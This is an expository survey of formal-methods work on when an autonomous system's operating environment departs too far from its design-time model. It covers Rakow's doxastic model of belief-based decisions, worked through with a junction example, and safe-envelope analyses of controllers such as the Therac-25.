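# Robustness of strategies and beliefs when a system's application domain departs from its design-time domain

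## The question and the concepts it needs

Engineers design an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a warehouse robot, using a model of the environment they expect it to meet. This model is the design-time domain, and it includes everything they assumed when they built and checked the system, such as the roads, the other traffic and the sensor errors. The application domain is the environment in which the system actually operates. The two never match fully, and a deviation is any specified difference between them. Most deviations are harmless. For example, a car tested among grey lampposts drives just as well among green ones. Other deviations make the system's choices useless or dangerous, and a system that picks its own actions will keep picking them in either case unless somebody has worked out which deviations it can tolerate.

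*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Astrid Rakow, 2022) models a system that acts on its beliefs about the world ("doxastic" means "relating to belief"). The paper belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. The model treats the design-time domain as the truth and leaves the gap to the real world for later design steps. Towards the end, Rakow announces a plan to develop notions of "strategic/belief formation robustness", which would specify when an application domain "differs too much from the envisioned design time domain" for the system to take autonomous decisions. The plan is a single sentence, with no definition after it.

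A year later Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, divided the question into narrower ones. Given the way a system forms its beliefs, Rakow asks "how much can the real world deviate from the design-time world?" and how much timing error, jitter in the measured values and misclassification of objects the system can tolerate. Rakow also wants the system to be stable, so that it rarely has to replan and starts early enough when it must. Most of this is again future work. The narrower questions help because one can measure a delay or an error rate, but there is no measure of how much the world deviates overall. The question is still current in the wider field. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) counts uncertainty in perception as an open challenge that traditional verification does not usually capture well.

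### Worlds, strategies and goals

In Rakow's running example, a car named Ego, the system under design, drives along one lane from tile 1 and can turn left across the oncoming lane at tile 2. A second car, Other, approaches from tile 4. If Other is slow, it advances one tile per step. If it is fast, it covers two tiles in its first step and one in each step after that. Fast cars are red and slow cars are blue. Ego has a colour sensor, but its distance sensor is broken.

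A transition system describes such a world as a set of states, with an arrow for each way one state can lead to another. For example, an arrow leads from the state "Ego on 1, a slow Other on 4" to "Ego on 2, Other on 3". Rakow uses a Kripke structure, a transition system in which each state is labelled with the basic statements true in it and each arrow with the actions that bring about the transition.

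A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each history the system can distinguish. If two histories look the same to the system's sensors, the strategy must assign them the same action. For example, Ego's strategy might be to drive forward one tile, then turn if Other looks red and continue straight if it looks blue.

How well a strategy does depends on everything else that moves, which Rakow treats as a single opponent. The result is a two-player game in which Ego and the environment choose their moves simultaneously at each step, and the two moves together determine the next state. For example, Ego might drive forward while the environment moves Other two tiles. The game is zero-sum, so the environment wins exactly when Ego misses its goals. Real traffic isn't hostile, but the assumption is useful because a strategy that wins against a hostile environment also wins against an indifferent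 one.

The goals are formulas of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about whole courses of events. The operator □ ("always") expresses safety, as in □(Ego and Other are not both on the crossing tile), and ◇ ("eventually") expresses progress, as in ◇(Ego has completed the turn). An "always" goal is refuted as soon as it is violated, but no finite drive can refute this "eventually" goal, because the turn might still come. Rakow ranks the goals, with safety before the turn. The goal level is the number of goals, counting from the top, that are certain to be achieved whatever the environment does: level 1 for no collision, level 2 for no collision and the turn, and level 0 for neither.

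In the design-time domain, Ego's strategy does as well as any strategy could. A fast Other has already cleared the crossing when Ego gets there, so Ego turns. A slow Other would reach the crossing at the same step as Ego, so Ego drives on and gives up the turn. Because Other may be slow, the goal level is 1.

A strategy proved against a hostile opponent is robust only against the moves that the model allows the opponent. In the design-time domain, Other starts on tile 4 and the environment has no move that puts it on tile 5, so the proof does not cover the case where Other is on tile 5.

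### Belief as a set of possible worlds

Ego never has direct access to the true state. It relies instead on a belief, which is the set of worlds it treats as possible at a given moment. Each world is a transition system with a past, a current state and possible futures, so Ego can simulate an action before taking it. A belief here is a data structure, and the term does not imply a mind. If the colour sensor fails, for instance, Ego's belief contains one world with a fast red Other and one with a slow blue Other. A belief need not include the true world.

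Belief formation is the function that maps observations and built-in knowledge to beliefs. The built-in knowledge consists of hard beliefs, which are statements the system treats as known whether or not they are true. Rakow's examples include "A red car is fast" and "If A promises to give way, I can rely on it", and the second shows that much can depend on a single hard belief.

When a belief contains several worlds, the best action may differ between them. In Rakow's example, a car needs the nearest filling station and considers it possible that the station is to the left or to the right, so no single turn is best in both worlds. A system is decisive if some action is best in every world it considers possible. A deviation can cause two kinds of damage. It can leave the system without a best action, which the system can detect by examining its own belief. It can also leave the system decisive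 but wrong, in which case the current belief contains no sign of the error.

### Four places where a deviation can sit

Researchers on "novelty" in AI have sorted such differences by where they occur. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, runs a programme on novelty called SAIL-ON. *NovPhy* (2023), which presents a testbed for physical reasoning, gives the programme's definition of a novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in an agent's model of the outside world, including other agents. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) distinguishes novelty in the world, in the observations and in the agent's own state. A slightly different division is more useful for Rakow's question.

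**How the world moves.** On ice, a fast Other spins its wheels and moves one tile instead of two in its first step. It then reaches the crossing at the same time as Ego, which has turned because a fast car would normally be gone by then.

**Sensor readings.** Wrong readings can be part of the design-time domain. Rakow's includes a sensor that swaps red and blue while the cars are two or more tiles apart and reads correctly once they are closer. Ego does not have to decide until after its first step, when the reading is correct. If the readings arrive one step late, Ego decides on the swapped colour and turns in front of a slow car, so the timing tolerance of this belief formation is less than one step. The error rate alone also does not determine whether Ego is safe. If Ego trusts its latest reading, an error in the first reading does no harm and an error in the second can cause a collision,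 though one reading in two is wrong in both cases. An answer to the question about misclassified objects must therefore specify when the errors occur as well as how many there are.

**How other agents behave.** In the model, Other's driver is part of the environment, and a fast car whose driver hesitates follows the same path as a fast car on ice. The distinction still matters because drivers, unlike ice, can respond to Ego's strategy. If drivers notice that a certain make of car always gives way, some may stop giving way to it, and then the strategy has caused the deviation.

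**Things for which the system has no concept.** A system with finite resources can represent only finitely many beliefs, and its engineers fix the list. Ego's list allows for junctions at tile 2 or 3, roads of up to six tiles, and an oncoming car that is either fast or slow, but not for a cyclist. A better sensor would not help, because belief formation can only choose from the list. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot told to move a book from a table to a sofa. The robot may identify all three objects correctly while its model omits whatever is blocking the grasp, or whether the book will lie stably where it is put. That paper, too, leaves for further research how the robot could determine that its model omits something important.

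All four places compare the application domain with the design-time domain rather than with a particular system's experience. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) argues for a similar choice, because if novelty is relative to an agent's experience, two agents can't be compared on the same novelty unless their experiences were identical. The drawback is that we can't tell from a description of the deviation alone how well prepared a given system is for it.

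### Strategy failure and belief failure

Suppose Other is a fast red car that starts on tile 5, and Ego believes exactly this. If the engineers built in "turn when Other is red" as a fixed rule, Ego turns, and Other moves from 5 to 3 to 2 and meets it on the crossing. This is a strategy failure, because the beliefs are right but the strategy no longer works. A system that works out its action afresh from its beliefs would have driven straight on. Such a system can still fail with true beliefs, but only if none of its available actions reaches the required goal level any more.

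In a belief failure, the strategy would have worked with correct beliefs. Rakow's example is a car, Ego, whose colour sensor permanently swaps red and blue, and which treats its readings as correct. The strategy "turn for a fast car, drive on for a slow one" is as good as before, but Ego believes a fast car is coming whenever a slow one is. Rakow points out that a car that chooses rationally on such beliefs takes the worst possible decisions.

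The two failures call for different repairs, and repairing the wrong part can cause problems later. An engineer who knows about the swapped colours might leave the beliefs alone and reverse the rule, so that the car turns when it believes "blue" and drives on when it believes "red". Rakow shows that this patch restores good behaviour. However, the patch also makes the car depend on its faulty sensor. If a garage later fits a working one, the patched car will turn in front of every slow car it meets.

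A false belief is adequate if it still singles out the right action. In another of Rakow's examples, Ego is wrong the whole time about Other's colour and about what the colours mean, yet it drives as well as a car with full access to the truth. A classifier's accuracy is therefore only indirect evidence about belief failure.

Whether an error is a false belief or a strategy failure depends partly on how engineers design the system. Possible worlds include possible futures, so a wrong assumption about ice is a false belief in a system that represents how fast cars pull away. The same crash is a strategy failure if the system follows the fixed rule "turn when red", which relies on the assumption without representing it.

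### What "too different" has to name

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but sets no metrics or thresholds for it. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that these cannot be set once for all systems, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. Anyone who claims a system is robust has to specify what must remain stable ("robustness of what") and under which changes ("robustness to what"). What must remain stable depends on the system's use, so the same drop in precision can make one system unusable but be acceptable in another. In their examples, a children's video filter may block some acceptable films as long as it lets no harmful ones through, while a shop may accept false alarms if its detector catches most thieves.

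Whether an application domain is too different from the design-time domain therefore depends on the requirement the system must meet. Rakow notes that engineers may decide to tolerate a system that mistakes a giant flower pot for a litter bin. The error does not matter for a car that only has to avoid hitting either object. The answer also depends on the system, as the junction example shows when Other's starting tile varies. The table assumes that Ego has the colour right and follows its original strategy.

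| Other starts on | Other is | Other's tile when Ego would be crossing | Ego's action | Level reached | Best level possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (as designed) | fast | 1 | turns | 2 | 2 |
| 4 (as designed) | slow | 2 | drives on | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | fast | 2 | turns | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | slow | 3 | drives on | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | fast | 3 | turns | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | slow | 4 | drives on | 1 | 2 |

If the requirement is level 1, Ego fails to meet it from tile 5 but meets it from tile 6, even though tile 6 is further from the design. The tolerated set, meaning all deviations under which a given system still meets a given requirement, therefore has a gap here, and no single distance cut-off can describe the set. The set also depends on the system: a car that never turns has no gap because it meets level 1 from every tile, though it never reaches its destination. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories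 of Novelty* builds the same kind of dependence into its dissimilarity measures, which vary with the task and have thresholds. It opens with the question of whether a noticeable change that doesn't affect an agent's performance is a novelty.

Control engineers have long defined robustness in roughly these terms, as a property that a given controller preserves across a given set of plants (the machines or processes under control). Rakow asks when a system should no longer decide for itself, which also depends on what would happen instead. Rakow observes that a car that cannot tell whether the road ahead is slippery has to keep choosing, because it cannot and should not stop instantaneously. A robot lawnmower in similar doubt could switch off. At the junction, the alternative can be worse than letting Ego decide. Suppose a slow Other starts on tile 5 and Ego turns, by mistake or by luck. Ego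 is now on the crossing tile and Other is on tile 3. If the engineers had given Ego an emergency stop as its fallback, using it here would cause a collision that driving on avoids.

On this reading, a deviation is too large when the system no longer meets its requirement and the alternative would do better. If the system fails its requirement but the alternative would do no better, the system should continue as it is.

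## A formal model of deciding on the basis of beliefs

Engineers need an exact account of how a system decides in the domain they planned for before they can work out how it will fare in a changed one. Rakow's 2022 paper gives such an account, and Rakow's 2023 report fills in many of the definitions. A system in this model makes observations, forms a belief from them, simulates its possible actions in the worlds the belief contains, and takes one that does best there. The action changes the true state of the world, which produces new observations and then a new belief.

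### The parts of the model

The model consists of a design-time domain, a prioritised list of goals, a set of observations, the hard beliefs, the possible beliefs and a belief formation.

In the design-time domain, every pair of actions, one by Ego and one by the environment, must lead from every state to some state. An impossible action, such as turning where there is no side road, leads to an "undefined" state that every strategy has to avoid. A domain can have several initial states; the junction has two, one with a slow blue car and one with a fast red car.

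The goals are again to avoid a collision and, with lower priority, to make the turn. A goal counts towards the goal level only if the strategy achieves it from every initial state.

An observation is a statement whose value Ego can read, such as its own position or the colour its sensor reports. The model treats Other's speed, Other's true colour and the reported colour as separate statements, so it can represent false readings.

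Each possible world in a belief has one or more states marked as current. The paths leading to a current state are the believed past, and the paths leading from it are the believed futures. An action may have an effect in a believed world that it never has in the design-time domain.

Hard beliefs restrict which possible beliefs the system may hold. A belief satisfies the formula K φ if φ is true on every path from every initial state of every world in the belief. It satisfies Kᶜ φ if φ is true on every path from every current state. K therefore covers what Ego believes has been true since the start of the manoeuvre, and Kᶜ covers the present and the future. At the junction Ego has five hard beliefs: Other is never beyond tile 4, Ego can turn only at tile 2, Ego started on tile 1, Other's type never changes, and Other is fast if it looks red and slow if it looks blue. Of the scenarios on Ego's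 list, only the one that matches the design-time domain satisfies all five.

The belief formation β assigns a belief β(h, K) to each observed history h and the set K of hard beliefs then in force. Rakow calls β knowledge-consistent if every belief it forms satisfies K, but does not require it to be rational. A system may take an object for a house at one moment and for a tree at the next, because in real systems several components build the belief together, and there may be no component that checks the result. Hard beliefs can't prevent such jumps, because they restrict the content of each belief, not how beliefs follow one another. Even if every belief must satisfy "Other's type never changes", Ego can believe that Other is a fast car now and a slow car one step later. Rakow sketches a second formal language for sequences of beliefs, in which engineers could require stability, and leaves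 its study to future work.

### The junction step by step

The table shows Ego starting from tile 1 and Other from tile 4, with the sensor that swaps colours at a distance. Ego trusts its latest reading.

| | Other is slow and blue | Other is fast and red |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | red | blue |
| First belief | Other is fast | Other is slow |
| Simulated plan | forward, then turn | forward, then straight on |
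| First action | forward | forward |
| Positions after one step | Ego on 2, Other on 3 | Ego on 2, Other on 2 in its own lane |
| Second reading | blue | red |
| Second belief | Other is slow | Other is fast |
| Second action | straight on | turn |
| Positions after two steps | Ego on 3, Other on 2 | Ego on the crossing tile, Other on 1 |
| Goals achieved | no collision | no collision, turn |

Ego's first belief is false in both columns, but this does no harm because both plans based on it begin with a step forward.

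### Three kinds of strategy

Rakow distinguishes strategies by the information they use. A truth-observing strategy assigns an action to each history of true values of a chosen set of statements. One such strategy uses Other's actual speed and turns if Other is fast. Ego cannot run this strategy because it has no speed sensor, but the strategy serves as a benchmark for what is achievable.

A belief-observing strategy (Rakow's term is "doxastic strategy") assigns an action to each sequence of beliefs. This is the strategy that Ego actually follows. The definition does not require the action to make sense given what the beliefs contain, so a belief-observing strategy can use beliefs as mere labels.

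A simulated strategy, which Rakow calls a possible-worlds strategy, assigns an action to each history inside a believed world. Ego tries it out within its current belief. A simulated strategy can depend on every statement in the believed worlds, because those worlds are Ego's own data.

In Rakow's model, one strategy dominates another if its goal level is at least as high. For simulated strategies, this must hold in each world of the belief separately. A simulated strategy is decisive if it prescribes the same action at every current state of every world in the belief. Ego decides autonomously if it takes an action prescribed by a simulated strategy that is decisive and dominates all others. For example, if Ego has reached tile 2 and believes that Other is fast, turning achieves both goals in the believed world and driving on achieves only one, so turning is the only autonomous decision.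 The choice depends only on the current belief, so that belief must include anything Ego needs to remember.

A system can decide autonomously and still do badly, so an autonomous-decisive system is defined as one that always decides autonomously and whose goal level in the design-time domain no truth-observing strategy exceeds. In the 2022 paper, the truth-observing strategy has access only to what the system can observe. In the 2023 report, it has access to everything, and Rakow calls a system that matches it "optimal".

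The difference matters when the sensors are inadequate. Suppose a filling station may be on the left or on the right, no sensor shows which, and the car always believes it is on the left. Nobody with the same sensors could guarantee finding the station by the shortest route, so the car meets the 2022 definition. It fails the 2023 definition because a driver who could see the station would always find it. Both definitions require the system to make the best use of its sensors, but the 2023 definition also requires those sensors to be good enough for the task.

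### Testing the definition

The car whose sensor swaps the colours at every distance can be patched by reversing its rule. The patched rule is a belief-observing strategy that does as well as any truth-observing strategy. However, Ego now turns exactly when its own simulation of the turn ends in a collision, so it does not decide autonomously. Rakow calls such a system automatic because it follows rules that its engineers fixed in advance, whatever it believes.

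If Ego follows its simulations instead, every decision is autonomous, but Ego turns in front of slow cars and its goal level drops to 0. Neither version is autonomous-decisive. The engineers could also make Ego autonomous-decisive by keeping the faulty sensor and changing the belief formation, so that a blue reading leads to the belief that Other is fast. This is compatible with the hard belief that fast cars look red, because that belief only concerns how Other looks in the believed world, where Other does look red.

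In Rakow's other test, a car is unsure of its own position. The sensor again swaps colours only at a distance, but Ego thinks it may be on tile 1 or already at the junction. If its first reading is red, its belief contains two worlds, both with a fast Other. The best action is a step forward in one world and an immediate turn in the other. No dominant strategy is decisive here, so Ego cannot decide autonomously. If the engineers know that Ego always starts on tile 1, they could still build an automatic car that drives forward one tile and then turns if the first reading was blue, since the first reading is always wrong. They could also give Ego its starting position as a hard belief, which would remove the second world and let Ego decide for itself.

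In both tests, an automatic car succeeds where an autonomous one with the same beliefs fails. Rakow nevertheless expects autonomous systems to cope better with new situations, because they can extrapolate where no rule applies and because rules for rare events are hard to check in operation. As Rakow acknowledges, this argument assumes that the system has a robust model of the world to extrapolate from. A car with a poor model will extrapolate just as readily, so robustness then depends on the car's beliefs instead of its rules.

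### The decidability theorem

Rakow proves that when the engineers have fixed everything except the belief formation, an algorithm can always determine whether some knowledge-consistent belief formation, together with some strategy, would make the system autonomous-decisive. If so, the algorithm can construct both. The proof treats the choice of a belief as a move in a game.

1. For each possible belief, find the best actions. The algorithm merges all worlds of the belief into one transition system and finds the highest goal level that any strategy can reach in it. Then it takes each action in turn, makes it the only one allowed at the current states, and checks whether that level is still within reach.
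2. Copy the design-time domain and replace each of Ego's actions with the beliefs that would justify it. For example, the arrow for turning at tile 2 now carries the belief that Other is fast. If no belief compatible with the hard beliefs justifies an action, its arrow leads to the undefined state.
3. Find the highest goal level that a truth-observing strategy can reach in the original domain.
4. Search the copy for a strategy that reaches this level and relies only on what Ego can observe. Ego's moves in the copy are beliefs, so such a strategy assigns a belief to each observed history, which is what a belief formation does. If there is no such strategy, no suitable belief formation exists.

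The proof relies on strategy synthesis, the automatic construction of a strategy from temporal-logic goals. In the worst case, the running time of synthesis grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goals. With n goals and m actions, the first step alone can require n + m syntheses for every possible belief. The last step must also handle hidden information. *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Tabajara, 2020) notes that synthesis with hidden information had remained theoretical for goals about infinite runs, and describes two algorithms that are practical to implement when runs are finite. A manoeuvre such as a left turn ends, so the restriction to finite runs may be acceptable for Ego. Rakow intends the method for early design, when models are still small and engineers are choosing sensors.

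### Where the definition is too weak

Goal levels measure only what is certain, so some poor systems can count as autonomous-decisive. Suppose that, whatever the sensor reports, Ego forms the belief that Other is slow. Ego then always drives straight on and never collides, so its goal level is 1. The best truth-observing strategy also has level 1, because Other may be slow. All of Ego's actions are best according to its beliefs, and those beliefs satisfy all five hard beliefs. Ego is therefore autonomous-decisive under both of Rakow's definitions, although it will never turn left. The algorithm in the proof could return Ego's belief formation as a correct answer.

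A stricter test would compare strategies in each situation separately. Finkbeiner (2022), in *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*, uses remorsefree dominance, under which a strategy may miss its goal in a situation only if every alternative would have missed it too. The car that never turns fails this test, because turning would have worked with a fast Other. However, some problems have no dominant strategy in this sense. For example, if a car can't tell whether the filling station is to the left or to the right, each turn is worse than the other in one of the two cases.

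*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) constructs strategies for ranked goals and shows that such a strategy always exists. At every point in a run, the strategy guarantees as many goals as possible whatever the environment does, and keeps as many of the others as possible open in case the environment helps. Once a fast Other has moved two tiles, Ego can be certain of completing the turn, so such a strategy must make the turn. The extra computing time grows only with the square of the number of goals. However, the paper assumes that the system sees the complete state, whereas Ego sees neither Other's position nor its speed. The result would have to be extended to hidden information before it could repair Rakow's definition.

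Rakow's definition and proof also give different results for one kind of case in the paper. Suppose the sensor reports no colour at all, and Ego has reached tile 2 with a belief that contains one world with a slow Other and one with a fast Other. When the worlds are considered separately, the best strategy turns in one and drives on in the other, so Ego is undecided, as Rakow also concludes in the 2023 report. The algorithm, however, merges the two worlds before it looks for the highest goal level. In the merged system that level is 1, and driving on reaches it from both current states. The algorithm therefore returns "drive on" as a best action, which makes Ego decisive.

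The algorithm's result is arguably more sensible than the definition's. Rakow suggests weakening an undecided system's goals to "if you are uncertain, choose the safe option", and merging the worlds has the same effect here. But the discrepancy would matter to engineers who want indecision to trigger a fallback, which in this situation would start under the definition but not under the algorithm. The car that is unsure of its position is undecided under both, because it cannot turn on tile 1 and would miss the turn if it drove past the junction.

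### What the model assumes about the world

The design-time domain, the possible beliefs and the actions must all be finite, because the algorithm goes through the beliefs and actions one by one. Engineers therefore have to round continuous quantities such as distance and speed, as with the tiles in the junction example. The algorithm's answer applies only to the rounded model, so two cars that are safe in the model because they are on different tiles might still touch in reality.

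Treating everything outside Ego as one hostile opponent keeps the problem decidable. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information* (2014) notes that games with hidden information are undecidable with as few as three players, even for safety goals. A theorem like Rakow's may therefore not hold for several cars that each decide based on their own observations.

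Assuming that others are hostile also reduces performance. If two cars at a crossing each assume that the other may drive off at any moment, neither can enter safely, so both wait. In *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper co-written by Rakow, cars can resolve such situations by communicating. One example is a car whose radar indicates that an approaching car is fast, while its lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, indicates that the approaching car is slow. The car can stay in its lane safely in either case, but it wants to change lanes. It first asks the other car for its speed, then if necessary for its plans, and then whether it will adopt the first car's goals as its own. If that fails, the two cars negotiate which goals to give up. Each answer removes worlds from the belief until one strategy works in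 all those that remain. The method replaces the pessimistic assumption about the other car with the assumption that it tells the truth.

Ego can't have beliefs about what others believe. For instance, it can't represent that Other will slow down because Other's driver thinks Ego has priority. Rakow argues that such beliefs matter mainly for comfort functions, since safety-critical systems usually rely on cautious approximations. This argument holds well for collision avoidance, because a strategy that is safe against every modelled move is safe whatever the other driver thinks. It is weaker for making the turn, which Ego may have to give up if it can't predict that Other will yield.

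Hypergame theory studies this kind of prediction. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) describes games in which each player acts on its own, possibly false, picture of the game. In a first-level hypergame, no player knows that the pictures differ. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows this and can reason about the others' pictures. Rakow's model is simpler than either, because only Ego has a picture and the environment follows the true rules. Adding levels would not correct every error. In one of the survey's examples, a rock-paper-scissors player does not know that scissors is an available move. That player needs a longer list of moves, just as Ego needs a longer list of possible worlds before it can take a cyclist into account.

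### The design-time domain as the truth

Rakow compares the design-time domain to a training set that captures the known aspects of the world. If the engineers left ice out of this domain, a car can be optimal by every definition above and still crash on an icy road.

Jiang and Naumov (2024), in *The Logic of Doxastic Strategies*, come closer to saying what success depends on. Unlike Rakow, they use "doxastic strategy" for a strategy that rests on trusted data. It must work in every state that agrees with the observed data and in which the trusted data are trustworthy. Their example is a Patriot air-defence battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile in Saudi Arabia in February 1991, in an attack that killed 28 American soldiers. The system computed a launch direction from the missile's position, its velocity and the time since the measurement. Position and velocity were right, but after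 more than 100 hours of operation a rounding error had put the radar and launcher clocks about 0.34 seconds apart. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time.

In Jiang and Naumov's logic, each claim that a strategy will work comes with a list of the data it depends on. For Ego, the list would include the second colour reading but not the first. Engineers can use such a list to see what to check in a new domain, which they cannot do with Rakow's definitions. However, the logic treats each piece of data as either trustworthy or not, so a clock that is off by a thousandth of a second counts the same as one that is off by a third of a second. The logic can identify the clock as critical, but it does not give the error that the battery could have tolerated.

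In Rakow's model, even the belief formation covers only the observed histories that can occur in the design-time domain. At the junction as designed, a red first reading is always followed by a blue one, and vice versa. If a garage replaces the sensor with one that works at every distance, a fast car will look red twice. The model assigns no belief to that history, and the theorem does not help the engineers choose one.

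## The set of deviations a strategy tolerates

The most direct way to extend Rakow's definitions beyond the design-time domain is to compute the set of deviations that a finished system tolerates. Since 2020, researchers in software engineering and control have developed ways to do this for small systems, many of them machines whose environment is a human operator or a network.

### Deviations as sequences of events

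*A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) describes an environment by the sequences of events it can produce, such as the keys an operator presses. A deviation is a sequence that the machine permits but the normal environment never produces. The machine's robustness is the largest set of such sequences under which it still satisfies its requirement.

To compute this set, the program first finds the machine's weakest assumption, which is the largest set of environment behaviours that cannot lead to a violation. It then subtracts the normal behaviour. The remaining set may be infinite, so the program groups sequences that leave normal behaviour at the same point with the same event, and displays the shortest sequence from each group.

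One test compares two protocols for sending messages. The naive protocol is designed for a perfect channel. The alternating-bit protocol labels each message 0 or 1 and resends it until the matching acknowledgement arrives. The naive protocol tolerates 4 groups of deviations, and the alternating-bit protocol tolerates 107. Lost, duplicated or corrupted messages account for 99 of the 107. In the other 8, the sender receives an acknowledgement that the receiver never sent, and nobody had known that the protocol could tolerate this.

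These counts are a poor measure of robustness. Of the 107 groups, 23 are the same fault, a message lost on its way to the receiver, at different points in the exchange. A weak requirement also makes any system look more robust. The researchers expected no groups for the naive protocol but found four. All four involve a corrupted label, which the protocol tolerates only because the requirement is that inputs and outputs alternate, with no condition on labels.

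### Deviations as added arrows

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) models a deviation as a set d of arrows added to the environment model. Each arrow is a triple (q, a, q′), where q and q′ are states of the environment and a is an action. At the icy junction, for example, an added arrow leads from "Ego on 1, a fast Other on 4" to "Ego on 2, a fast Other on 3". A controller tolerates d if it still meets its safety requirement in the environment with the added arrows. Ego does not tolerate the icy arrow, because Ego still turns.

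For safety requirements, only added arrows matter, because removing arrows just removes possible courses of events, which cannot create a violation. For the same reason, a controller that tolerates d also tolerates every subset of d. The tolerated set can therefore be described by its maximal members, the deviations that become unsafe if any further arrow is added. These maximal deviations form the controller's safe envelope. Engineers can also add a constraint that excludes deviations they consider physically impossible or irrelevant.

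The paper's small example has an environment with states 1, 2 and 3 that starts in state 1. Action "a" leads from 1 to 2, after which only "b" is possible. The controller never allows "b". The requirement is that "a" occurs at most twice and "b" never. Added "b" arrows do no harm, since the controller blocks them, so only the "a" arrows matter. Without further constraints there are three maximal deviations:

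| "a" arrows in the deviated environment | Longest possible run of "a" |
|---|---|
| 1→2, 1→3, 2→3 | two, through 1→2→3 |
| 1→2, 1→3, 3→2 | two, through 1→3→2 |
| 1→2, 3→1, 3→2, 3→3 | one, because nothing leads to state 3 |

The controller tolerates either 2→3 or 3→2 alone, but if both are possible, the environment could alternate between 2 and 3 forever. Engineers who test deviations one at a time would miss this.

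An added arrow can also be followed any number of times. The requirement would still hold if "a" led from state 1 back to state 1 just once, but as an arrow this loop can repeat without limit, so no maximal deviation contains it. Sequences of events can express a fault that happens once. To express one with arrows, engineers have to build a counter into the states or rule out repetition through the constraint.

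Each controller has exactly one envelope, although that list may have several entries. Suppose a controller had two different lists, and d were on the first but not the second. Since the controller tolerates d, the second list must contain a strictly larger deviation that includes d. The first list must in turn contain something at least as large as that deviation. The first list would then contain both d and a larger deviation that includes d, which the definition forbids.

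*On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (2021) presents an earlier version of the idea. It compares deviations by the behaviour they add under the controller, so transitions that the system can never reach do not count. This gives a single maximal deviation whenever the requirement only forbids certain states. "At most twice" is a different kind of requirement because it depends on a count.

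The gap at the junction causes no difficulty because the envelope compares deviations by inclusion, not by distance. Suppose the model already describes how a fast car drives from tiles 5 and 6, and a deviation adds an arrow that places Other on one of them at the start. Ego tolerates the arrow to tile 6 but not the one to tile 5.

One controller is at least as robust as another if every entry in the second controller's envelope is contained in some entry of the first's. If each tolerates something the other does not, neither ranks higher. A high rank does not make a controller useful. If only Other's movements can deviate, the car that never turns tolerates every deviation, so no controller ranks above it.

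### The Therac-25 and the Therac-20

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine with a design flaw that caused overdoses, several of them fatal. It could fire an electron or X-ray beam, and a component called the flattener had to be in place for X-rays. In Meira-Góes and colleagues' model, the environment is a nurse who presses "x" or "e" to choose the beam, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. Both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, pass ordinary verification when the nurse follows this routine.

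When the nurse can fire at most once, the Therac-20 is strictly more robust than the Therac-25. It tolerates a nurse who selects the electron beam, moves back with the "up" key and switches to X-rays. On the Therac-25, a nurse who does this can fire before the flattener has rotated into place. The Therac-20 has hardware interlocks that prevent this, which the Therac-25's design omitted because of their cost. The Therac-25's envelope becomes equivalent to the Therac-20's if its software is changed so that the terminal ignores all keys from the "beam ready" message until the turntable is in position.

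Zhang and colleagues had already analysed a similar machine and a redesign that accepts "b" only after the beam has changed mode. Their program took 958 milliseconds to find three groups of operator errors that only the redesign tolerates, and it found none that only the original tolerates. In their model the dangerous switch is from X-rays to electrons, the reverse of the later paper. Both papers equate their scenario with the real accidents, so an envelope's details evidently depend on how the modellers describe the machine.

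Both teams also knew about the flaw before they built their models. The comparison exposes it because the models include the time a component needs to change position or mode. If the models treated the switch as instant, they would contain no race between the operator and the machine. An envelope can show which orders of events are dangerous, but only for events that someone has already put into the model.

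The other case studies did not start from a known repair. A pump that dispenses pain medicine tolerates a nurse turning it off early, but not someone unexpectedly unplugging it. The gates for London's Oyster travel card are supposed to prevent passengers from tapping in with one card and out with another, and they tolerate no deviations.

The researchers compared two requirements for the same voting machine controller. The stricter one forbids a corrupt official from selecting, voting for or confirming a candidate, and the weaker one forbids only confirming. The controller's envelope was the same under both requirements, because an official who can confirm a vote can also change it first. The researchers suggest requiring a password for confirmation, which would remove this single point of failure.

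### Computing the envelope

*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing every possible set of added arrows quickly becomes impossible. Its example is a factory machine with a buffer that holds one part. The model has 6 states, 3 actions and 7 arrows. A deviation could add any of the remaining 6 × 3 × 6 − 7 = 101 arrows, so there are 2¹⁰¹ possible deviations.

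Meira-Góes and colleagues use a faster method:

1. Add every possible arrow to the environment and combine the result with the controller and the requirement. The combined system contains every way in which a deviation could cause a violation.
2. Find the states from which the original arrows alone cannot lead to a violation.
3. For each subset of these states, find the largest part that the original arrows never leave, and delete the added arrows that do leave it. If this part includes the initial state, the remaining added arrows form a tolerated deviation.
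4. Discard every deviation that is contained in another.

In the worst case, the running time doubles with each additional state in the combined system. In practice, a shortcut that skips groups of unconnected states makes the analysis much faster. With the shortcut, the analysis took 4.9 seconds for the Therac-25, 0.6 seconds for the Therac-20 and 1.9 seconds for the pump on a laptop. Without it, every case except the three-state example exceeded a five-minute limit. However, the environments in these studies were tiny, with at most 11 states.

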